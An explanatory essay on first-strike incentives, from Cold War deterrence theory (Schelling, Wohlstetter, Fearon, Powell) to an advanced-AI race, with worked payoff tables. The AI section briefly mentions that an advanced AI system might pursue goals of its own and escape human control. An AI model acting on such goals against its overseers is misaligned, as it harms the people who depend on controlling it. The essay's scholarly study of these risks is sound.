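# First-strike incentives when one side may gain a decisive capability, from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

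## What first-strike incentives are

A first-strike incentive is a reason for a state to attack a rival now instead of waiting to see what the rival does. Strategists worked out most of the theory during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear weapons and feared a surprise attack by the other. Scholars of international relations have since applied it to advanced artificial intelligence, which some think could shift power between states as abruptly as the atomic bomb did.

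First-strike incentives can arise when State A is close to gaining a capability that could overpower State B, B has nothing to match it, and both states know this. Even if neither wants war for its own sake, B has a reason to act before A is ready, and A has a reason to use its advantage before it fades. Each also has a reason to strike quickly if it thinks the other is about to.

### Prevention, preemption and the fading lead

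B's attack is preventive if B strikes to keep A from getting the capability and no attack by A is imminent. Israel launched a preventive attack in June 1981, when its aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israel's leaders expected the reactor to let it build one some years later.

A state attacks preemptively out of a more immediate fear that the other side is about to attack. In June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai, Israel struck Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a morning. Such attacks are rare, even when the military case for them is good. In October 1973, Israel's leaders had warning of an Egyptian attack but held back because they judged that striking first would do too much political damage.

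A is tempted to use its lead while it has one. In November 1937 Hitler told the heads of Germany's armed forces that the country must go to war by 1943–45 at the latest. According to the minutes, which German History in Documents and Images publishes as *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937), he argued that Germany's equipment was modern but would become obsolete, that the secrecy of its "special weapons" could not last, and that other countries were rearming. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so the fading lead mainly explains his deadline.

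These categories can overlap. A state that is ahead may attack to stop others from catching up, which is prevention from a position of strength. The 2002 US National Security Strategy blurred the categories further by using "preemption" for attacks on enemies who were not about to strike. By the older usage, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war.

Preemption and prevention rest on different evidence. A state that preempts needs to know what its enemy is about to do, while a state that attacks preventively has to predict the enemy's strength and intentions years ahead, and events in those years may make the attack unnecessary. International law generally accepts preemption against an imminent attack but seldom accepts prevention.

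In a crisis, a side's incentive to strike preemptively depends on its first-strike advantage and on how likely an enemy attack seems. The first-strike advantage is the difference between how the side fares if it attacks first and how it fares if its enemy does. Even a large advantage gives it little reason to strike if an enemy attack seems unlikely.

### Reading a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent this in a table. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to wait or strike without seeing the other's decision. The rows are A's choices and the columns are B's. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. The payoffs only rank each side's four outcomes, from best (4) to worst (1).

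In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking looks like this:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by striking. If B strikes, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by striking. Striking is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both strike and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

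The outcome in which both sides strike is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the table, this means that A cannot gain by switching rows while B stays put, and B cannot gain by switching columns while A stays put. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, because A could move from 3 to 4 by striking. The two cells where only one side strikes are not equilibria either, because the side that waited could move from 1 to 2 by striking. In the bottom right cell, where both strike, a side that switched to waiting would drop from 2 to 1.

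Now let the top two payoffs change places, so that each state likes peace better than a successful surprise attack. That makes an assurance game:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best to wait if B waits and to strike if B strikes. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both strike. It is also called the stag hunt, which Brilliant's *Game Theory*, a page on a teaching website, uses as an example of a game with two equilibria.

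Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and A puts the chance of a strike by B at *p*, then waiting is worth 4 − 3*p* to A and striking is worth 3 − *p*, so striking is better once *p* passes one half. But a payoff of 1 is mild for a country that waits and is struck. If that payoff is −20 instead, the threshold drops to 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent. A state that prefers peace might then attack even if it thinks an attack by the other side is very unlikely. B can reason the same way about A, and Thomas Schelling's analysis of mutual fear begins from this point.

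In the assurance game, good evidence that the rival will wait is enough to keep the peace. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that waits is the most profitable one to attack, so such evidence doesn't help and only a change in the payoffs will. Repeating the game can change the payoffs, because players who expect to meet again can punish a defection or reward restraint. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not simply defect throughout. The mathematician John Nash replied that this showed little about a game that people play only once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strike that left the loser unable to respond would be much more like a game played once than a repeated one.

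Both tables also leave out time. They give A and B the same options at the same moment, but in the original situation A is growing stronger and B is not. B's incentive to strike preventively depends on that difference and on the commitment problem that comes with it, in which A may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain once it is the stronger side.

### Second strikes and decisive advantages

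The incentive to launch a surprise attack depends on what the victim can do afterwards. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the common belief that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. One journalist had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the odds of one of those bombers surviving the Russian attack at around one in a million, even in dispersed and heavily protected shelters. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

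Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Because the losses compound, a force with an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles would deliver only about a third of its weapons. An attacker can also concentrate on the hurdle where the force is weakest.

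When both sides can reliably survive a first strike and retaliate with ruinous force, the first-strike advantage mostly disappears, because the attacker is ruined anyway and the other side loses little by waiting. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a state so weak would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon still thinks war is possible. He compares past conflicts between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and present ones to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation and the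 side that cares more may win.

A decisive strategic advantage would be a way out of this condition. It is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that, against a nuclear-armed rival, the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They doubt that this will be possible, and Fearon doubts it more strongly.

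In practice, the definition is a matter of degree. A lead may be overwhelming against a state without nuclear weapons but useless against one that has them, and it may last two years or twenty. Governments also differ in what harm they consider "acceptable", so one might run a small risk of losing a city where another would not.

Karl Mueller, a deterrence specialist at RAND who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect from a technology, and when they expect it, will shape their decisions more than its actual rate of progress. A state could start a preventive war over an advantage that was never attainable, or fail to act while a rival gained a real one. Patell and Guest identify three things a rival of the United States would have to believe to feel threatened in this way: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United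 States is on course to gain it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Doubt about any of these weakens the case for attacking.

### Why AI enters the discussion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many people expect superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI because AI systems can help with the research that produces better AI systems, which can then help more. This loop may extend to designing and manufacturing chips. Rendall et al. think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

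A loop of this kind could make a small lead grow. Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart. While capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI then speeds up research so that capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead becomes a factor of four. The follower will get the same speedup half a year later, but in the meantime the gap is much wider. Whether such a gap would give the leader military dominance is disputed. New ideas must go through procurement and production, and spies may pass them to the follower before that process is finished.

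### How an AI system differs from a bomb

Advanced AI resembles the nuclear case in that a technical program may shift power between states, and outsiders can only estimate its progress. Rendall and colleagues count the fear of being overtaken and the danger of setting off a war as familiar hazards of any arms race. But several features of the nuclear case do not carry over to AI.

One difference between nuclear technology and AI is how easily military use can be separated from civilian use. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but they are narrow and rely on infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and intermixed that inspectors could not check a limit on military AI without seeing commercial and military secrets. A worried rival therefore cannot easily confirm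 that a program is harmless, but attacking it would also mean attacking a large part of the other country's economy.

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies lead AI development in the United States. This difference may not matter much to rivals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. They also note that the US government has already bought AI for military use from several of the leading firms. Private ownership does affect what rivals hear, though. Mueller observes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to talk up what AGI will do, and that the US government would have comparatively little influence over the message if it wanted to calm a nervous rival.

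AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained model is a set of computer files. Its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and anyone who steals the files has the model too. An AI lead might therefore be larger than a nuclear one while it lasts, and easier to lose. It is also harder to measure, because rivals cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or imitate what they can and put it to better use. A government with that plan would not want to attack its rival's data centers.

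AGI is also unlikely to have a clear moment of arrival. The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, left radioactive debris that American aircraft picked up within days, but AGI has no equivalent signal. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think it is already here. Among the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, expected AI to handle most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a long period of this uncertainty would be more dangerous than AGI itself, since each side would be guessing at what the other has. The uncertainty also leaves a preventive attacker without an obvious deadline, because B cannot tell whether it is early or already too late.

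Finally, an advanced AI system, unlike a bomb, might pursue goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of human control as the one danger in an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. "Going first" can therefore mean either that a state attacks a rival's AI project, much as Israel attacked Osirak, or that a state or company deploys its own system before anyone has established that it is safe, so that a rival does not deploy one first.

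## How mutual fear can start an attack neither side wants

In his 1958 RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two states that both prefer peace could go to war through fear alone. The paper, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Even if the burglar believes the householder is peaceful, he may worry that the householder will shoot out of fear.

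Two states may each strike first because each thinks the other may. Schelling pointed out that business partners face the same problem when they suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money, so it can arise between any people who lack confidence in each other, even if they are not enemies.

### How likely an attack has to be

Some invented numbers show when fear is enough to justify a strike. Let 0 stand for continued peace, and let lower numbers be worse:

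| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| A strikes | −40, −100 | −70, −70 |

This is another assurance game. If *p* is the chance that B strikes, waiting is worth −100*p* to A, and striking is worth −40(1 − *p*) − 70*p* = −40 − 30*p*. Striking is better for A when 70*p* is greater than 40, which means *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

If A strikes when B would have waited, A ends up 40 worse off than if it had waited too. If A waits when B strikes, A ends up 30 worse off than if it had struck too. A should therefore strike only if the odds of an attack by B are higher than 40 to 30, a probability of about 57 per cent. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He used a simpler formula in which a side that strikes gets the same payoff whether or not the other side strikes too. With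 these numbers, his formula would put the critical risk at 40 per cent, so the threshold depends heavily on what a state expects to happen if both attack at once.

Now suppose both sides protect their forces well enough that a first strike cannot prevent a terrible retaliation. Striking first is worth −90 and a war in which both strike is worth −95, while suffering a first strike is still worth −100. A needless strike would leave A 90 worse off, while striking when the other side also attacks would leave A only 5 better off than not striking. The threshold therefore rises to 18/19, or about 95 per cent, so A would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense.

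A new capability could have the opposite effect. If it makes a successful first strike worth +20, perhaps because the attacker could destroy nearly all of the victim's forces, and the other payoffs stay as in the table, striking gives A 20 instead of 0 if B waits, and −70 instead of −100 if B strikes. A then does better by striking, however unlikely it thinks an attack by B is. If both sides have the capability, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both strike.

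The outcome is no better if only A has the capability. B still likes peace best, but it knows A will strike whatever B does. B then gets −100 if it doesn't strike and −70 if it does, so it strikes as well.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

The burglar story also suggests that small fears grow as each side thinks about the other's fears, until a slight risk of war becomes a large one. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to players who calculate correctly, or only to people who panic.

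Schelling first tried combining the layers of suspicion. P₁ is the chance that the other side simply wants to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks I want to attack, P₃ the chance that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. The total chance of an attack is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which comes to 27 per cent for just three layers of 10 per cent each. He rejected this approach because each layer is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and a player runs out of time or patience after a few.

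So he built a game in which both players know the probability that each will attack when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or a secret preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the probability is 20 per cent for each, a plan to wait is worth 0.64 and an attack is worth 0.4, so both plan to wait. If it is 80 per cent for each, a plan to wait is worth only 0.04 and an attack is worth 0.1, so both attack. The players switch from waiting to attacking when the probability passes 50 per cent.

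In Schelling's model, the two sides' fears do not multiply, contrary to his intuition. There is some chance that one side will attack by mistake or for reasons of its own. If that chance is too low to make either side strike first, and both sides know it, neither has reason to fear that the other will strike out of fear, so the chance of war stays the same. If it is high enough to make them strike first, both sides attack for certain.

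One dangerous player is enough to make both sides attack. Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and A has a 20 per cent chance. Planning to wait is worth 0.12 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks. B can work this out, so B attacks too and both get 0. But if A had no ability to surprise B, attacking would be worth nothing to A and planning to wait would be worth 0.08. A would wait, B would know it, and both would do better. A state can therefore gain by giving up some of its power to attack, provided its rival can see that it has done so. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the firm's vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

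The spiral returns when fear makes a player more likely to attack without producing a clear decision to attack or wait. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot by mistake. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous and more likely to shoot, which makes the householder more nervous still. Governments may behave this way even when their members are calm. Schelling imagined a committee whose members have different thresholds for war, so that the chance of a vote to attack rises with the danger.

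His main example was a warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse. With the same equipment, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it fears a surprise attack, it will require less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against seagulls. Its rival then has more to fear and may also require less evidence.

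Whether mutual fear levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking, and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees that the other will attack. Both end up at 4 per cent. If they add nine-tenths of a point instead, both end up at 20 per cent. If they add a full point or more, the risk keeps rising.

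Both sides would be safer if they made their warning systems less sensitive, but each has a reason to keep its own sensitive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both sides started out peaceful. An agreement would be hard to verify because inspectors looking at a radar can't see how long a government would wait to be sure in an emergency. Schelling therefore preferred changes that each side could observe, such as better equipment or forces less capable of surprise attack. The richer side might even benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

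His model assumes that both players know the basic risks, but real governments do not. A government that overestimates its rival's desire for war may attack even when the true risk is far below the threshold. Good communication can correct that mistake, but it cannot help if the risk really is above the threshold.

### Why vulnerable forces are dangerous

In the worked game, protecting both sides' forces raised the threshold from 57 to 95 per cent, with no change in how the sides felt about each other. Wohlstetter made a similar point by comparing the superpowers to gunmen in a Western duel. If each could destroy the other's forces by shooting first, a side that waited would take an extraordinary risk, however little it wanted a fight. Schelling has the survivor of such a duel explain, "He was about to kill me in self-defense." If both men were sure of living long enough to shoot back with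 good aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to its safety. Schelling reasoned that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. The larger force may also make the enemy more nervous, because all 2,000 could be used in a first strike.

Protecting a force is hard because a weapon that easily clears one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles, which run from peacetime operation to destruction of the target, may do worse at another. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles were hard to find, but an enemy might cut them off from the orders to fire. Their missiles were also small, which limited the decoys they could carry past enemy defenses and the damage they could do to people in shelters. Keeping bombers in the air protected them but was very expensive. In 1956 US bombers averaged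 31 hours of flying a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the force was airborne at any time.

Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. A $16 million enemy missile might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

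New weapons can make this problem worse for both sides. In the late 1950s the United States was preparing to put medium-range missiles in Europe to strengthen deterrence, at fixed sites without strong protection. Ellsberg argued that they would do little to deter a well-planned Soviet attack, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them first. But they would add a lot to an American first strike, giving the United States more to gain by attacking and Soviet leaders more to lose by waiting. In the worked game, if the new missiles worsen the Soviet payoff for suffering a first strike from −100 to −160 and change nothing else for the Soviet side, the Soviet threshold falls from 57 to 31 per cent. A Soviet government that feared an American attack would then be more likely to strike first.

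Political conflict still matters because it affects how bad waiting looks. Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders facing a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or revolts in Eastern Europe that might spread to Russia. An attack could then look like the smaller risk, even if it would bring very heavy losses. If waiting is worth −30 in the worked game even when the rival does not attack, the threshold drops from 57 to 25 per cent for vulnerable forces, but only from 95 to 92 per cent for well-protected ones. A coming shift in power can also make waiting look worse. Protecting forces can greatly reduce the incentive for a surprise attack, even though the political conflict remains.

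### Offense, defense and stability

The missiles in Europe are an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. States face this dilemma because no world government will protect them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

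The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defense look alike. A state that wants only to be safe then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and it has good reason to use them early. If defense has the advantage and looks different from offense, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone. The other combinations fall in between. For instance, when offense has the advantage but looks different from defense, peaceful states can show they are peaceful by what they buy, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning.

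The general claim that conditions favoring attack lead to fiercer competition and more war is hard to test because the balance between offense and defense is hard to measure. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) found only mixed historical support for it.

The balance between offense and defense also differs from first-strike advantage. Nuclear missiles can destroy cities, and no good defense against a large attack exists. But Jervis regarded missiles that can survive a first strike as having much the same effect as a strong defense, because they leave little advantage in striking first. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt people but can't damage the other side's striking force "profoundly defensive", since its owner gains nothing by using it first. He worried instead about accurate weapons aimed at missiles and bombers. By this reasoning, a treaty that bans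 the cruelest weapons and keeps the most precise ones could make war more likely.

RAND researchers Glenn Kent and David Thaler later tried to measure this incentive. Their *First-Strike Stability* (1989) defines the term as a condition in which neither superpower believes the two sides' nuclear forces give the other a motive to strike first in a crisis. Their index divides what each side would lose by striking first by what it would lose by waiting and being struck first, then combines the two sides' ratios. The closer a side's ratio is to 1, the less it gains by striking first. In the first version of the worked game, each side's ratio would be 40 to 100, or 0.4. With protected forces, it would be 0.9.

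The index measures how dangerous a crisis would be if one occurred, which is useful for comparing weapons. It does not forecast war, because it leaves out how likely war seems and how much each side values peace.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used the same approach a year earlier and found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and could reduce it, because the kinds of weapons and where each side based them mattered more. For example, if two states each go from 1,000 missile sites to 100 and put several warheads on every missile, an attacker has fewer targets to hit and can destroy several warheads with each hit.

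Missile defense can also help the side that attacks first more than the side that waits. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged first-strike stability robust but concluded that nationwide defenses, built in competition with the other side's missiles, would generally erode it. A defense that can stop 200 warheads is of little use against an attack with 5,000, but it could be very useful against the 300 that a victim has left after a first strike. AI that made hidden submarines easier to find could also favor the side that attacks first.

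### How many wars began this way

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found few preemptive wars, the kind that mutual fear would be expected to cause. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked in the near future. Only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 met that test. An essay from the Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

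Israel's attack in 1967 is a clearer case of an attack driven by fear than Germany's attack in 1914 or China's entry into Korea in 1950, where leaders also had other motives. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so Russian mobilization put German leaders under great pressure to attack. But some of them also wanted a war before Russia grew stronger. China entered Korea as American-led forces approached its border. Its leaders feared that the Americans might not stop there, but they also wanted to save a communist neighbor.

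Lindley's count is larger than Reiter's, but it includes preventive wars as well as preemptive ones. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. He put a war in this group if a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. He could not separate preemption from prevention because the data did not record how soon the attacker expected trouble. If Reiter is roughly right, most of these wars were preventive.

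One reason for the small number is that war is expensive. The teaching site Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that preemption requires a first-strike advantage larger than the costs of fighting, which is uncommon. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each would win an ordinary war half the time, and war would cost each of them 20. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60 per cent, an attack is worth 60 minus 20, or 40, to either side, so both do better by dividing the land equally and getting 50 each. But if striking first raises the chance to 75 per cent, an attack is worth 55. No division of 100 can give both sides that much, so peace is hard to keep even if both understand the situation perfectly.

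Reiter also emphasized politics. A state that strikes first may look like the aggressor and lose its allies' support, as Israel's leaders feared in October 1973. Governments that expect an attack can also make concessions, call for outside help or put their forces on alert, none of which the simple game includes.

Reiter's evidence is strong against the idea that mutual fear regularly turns crises into wars, but it is a weaker guide to nuclear war. Most of the 67 wars took place before anyone had nuclear weapons, and few involved a chance to disarm a major power in a single strike. A list of wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, so it can't show how often fear brought a state close to attacking. Preemptive wars can also account for much of the danger even if they are rare. One of the three was the First World War, which killed more people than most of the other wars put together.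 If the chance of a nuclear war through mutual fear were only one in 1,000 each year, it would be almost 5 per cent over fifty years.

### When the warning is false

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked data from the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, and within minutes established that there were none. Test data simulating a Soviet attack had entered the live warning system.

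How much an alarm like this should frighten a government depends on how likely it already thought an attack was. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 per cent. In a severe crisis, when the chance might already be one in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 91 per cent. That is far above the 57 per cent threshold for vulnerable forces in the worked game but below the 95 per cent threshold for protected ones, so a government with protected forces can wait and check whether the alarm is real.

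The 1979 false alarm came when few people expected a Soviet attack, and the United States had missile submarines at sea that would have survived one. Neither would necessarily be true during the next serious false alarm. Schelling also considered that a third country might stage an incident to make two others fight, and it would be hard to tell from a warning system who was responsible.

Wohlstetter warned that some of the usual ways of protecting forces, such as keeping them on high alert or spreading them out, increase the chance of an accident. He favored the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure for bombers. The bombers could take off on an uncertain warning but would turn back unless they received a definite order to continue, so a broken radio would not start a war. Missiles were a harder problem because nobody could reliably recall one after launch. A government therefore needed much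 clearer evidence before firing them, and it could safely wait for that evidence only if it expected its missiles to survive.

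## Why a coming shift in power can make war look better now

A declining state may prefer to fight while it can still win, even if its rival has no plans to attack. But this alone does not explain a war. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make large concessions to avoid war. A theory of preventive war has to explain why such concessions sometimes fail.

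### The bargain that ought to exist

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that this makes every war a puzzle, including the wars that leaders wanted. In the earlier example, two states dispute land worth 100, have even odds of winning, and each lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to each, and both do better with any split between 31 and 69. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 60 to it and nothing to the other. The stronger state will hold out for better terms, but both still do better than war with any split that gives it between 61 and 99.

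Fearon argued that private information is one reason rational leaders might still fail to settle. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a statement about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

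Another possible reason is that some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon doubted that this mattered much, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. He thought the commitment problem mattered more, in which nobody can force a side to keep its word.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gave the commitment problem a larger role and argued that indivisible prizes are an example of it. If two states had 60 to 40 odds in a war over a city, they could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the deaths and expense of war, but the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

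Powell also thought that private information is a poor explanation for some wars. After a few years of fighting, each side should have a good idea of the other's strength and determination, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him.

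A declining state may start a preventive war because nobody can enforce the rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered the stability of Austria-Hungary without going to war. Russia might have gladly promised restraint in exchange for peace. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with more, and Russia would have been tempted to take advantage. Fearon thought such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

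When power is about to shift, each side can understand the other's motives perfectly and still be unable to make a deal. This danger is different from the mutual fear that Schelling studied.

### A simple model

Let A be the rising state and B the declining one. In every period they divide a prize of 1, such as a year's revenue from a disputed territory. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. B would win a war now with probability *p*, but its chance in any later period is only *q*. War costs B a share *d* of the prize in every period, whether it wins or loses. B values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *f* of the same payoff today. The setup is Fearon's, except that he counted the cost of war as a lump sum.

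If B attacks now, it can expect *p* − *d* in every period. Since 1 + *f* + *f*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *f*), the attack is worth (*p* − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

If B waits, the most A can give it today is the whole prize, 1. From the next period on, A will give B only enough to keep it from fighting, which is *q* − *d* a period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *f*(*q* − *d*)/(1 − *f*). Comparing the two and rearranging, B attacks if

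*p* − *fq* > (1 − *f*)(1 + *d*).

If *f* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, war now is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. If B's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 2.8, so B attacks. If it will fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth 5.05, so B does not attack. B attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.54.

In the case where B attacks, both sides would prefer a deal to war. Suppose war would also cost A 0.1 a period. Giving B 55 per cent of the prize forever would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, while war now is worth only 5 to B and 3 to A. But in the next period A will have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war will be worth 6 to A and it will no longer settle for 4.5. B knows this today. To make up for what B will lose later, A would have to pay B 3.2 immediately, but A has only 1 to give.

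A can keep the peace if B's chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 per cent in six steps of five points instead of all at once. It can give B 95 per cent of the prize in the first period, 90 in the second, and so on down to 70 in the sixth, then 20 per cent in every later period. At every stage B gets what it could expect from fighting. B ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden decline, but A never has to promise more than it will later be willing to give. The slower decline gives A time to compensate B, which might otherwise require more at once than A has to give.

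Patience makes war more likely here, although it usually helps cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If B valued the next period only half as much as the present one, war would be worth 1 and waiting 1.2, so B would wait, taking the prize today and accepting its decline.

B does badly in this model because A takes everything it can after the shift. Powell showed more generally that bargaining must fail if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, even if B can hold out for the best terms that A would honor. He measured a side's power by what it could secure by fighting. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by fighting.

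In the example, all the prizes together are worth 10. B could secure 5 by fighting now and A could secure 3, so the surplus is 2. After the shift A could secure 6, which is worth 5.4 today. That is 2.4 more than A could secure now, which exceeds the surplus, so war follows. If B's chance of winning fell to 35 per cent instead of 30, A's gain would be 1.95, and the two could keep the peace as long as B got good terms. If B's chance fell to between about 34 and 54 per cent, the outcome would depend on which side had more bargaining power.

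Powell showed that the same condition covers preemptive attacks. A state that passes up a first strike gives its rival the chance to make one, so its odds of winning worsen at once. The condition also covers disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one main reason was that the Finns could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Fearon later found that such demands need not end in war if each concession changes the military odds only slightly, because the weaker side then does no better by fighting than by conceding again. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

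### Adding retaliation

In this model, the ordinary costs of war do little to deter a preventive attack. If *d* doubles to 0.2, war now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1.9, so B still attacks. Higher costs make attacking less attractive, but they also weaken B's bargaining position later, because A knows B will accept worse terms to avoid fighting.

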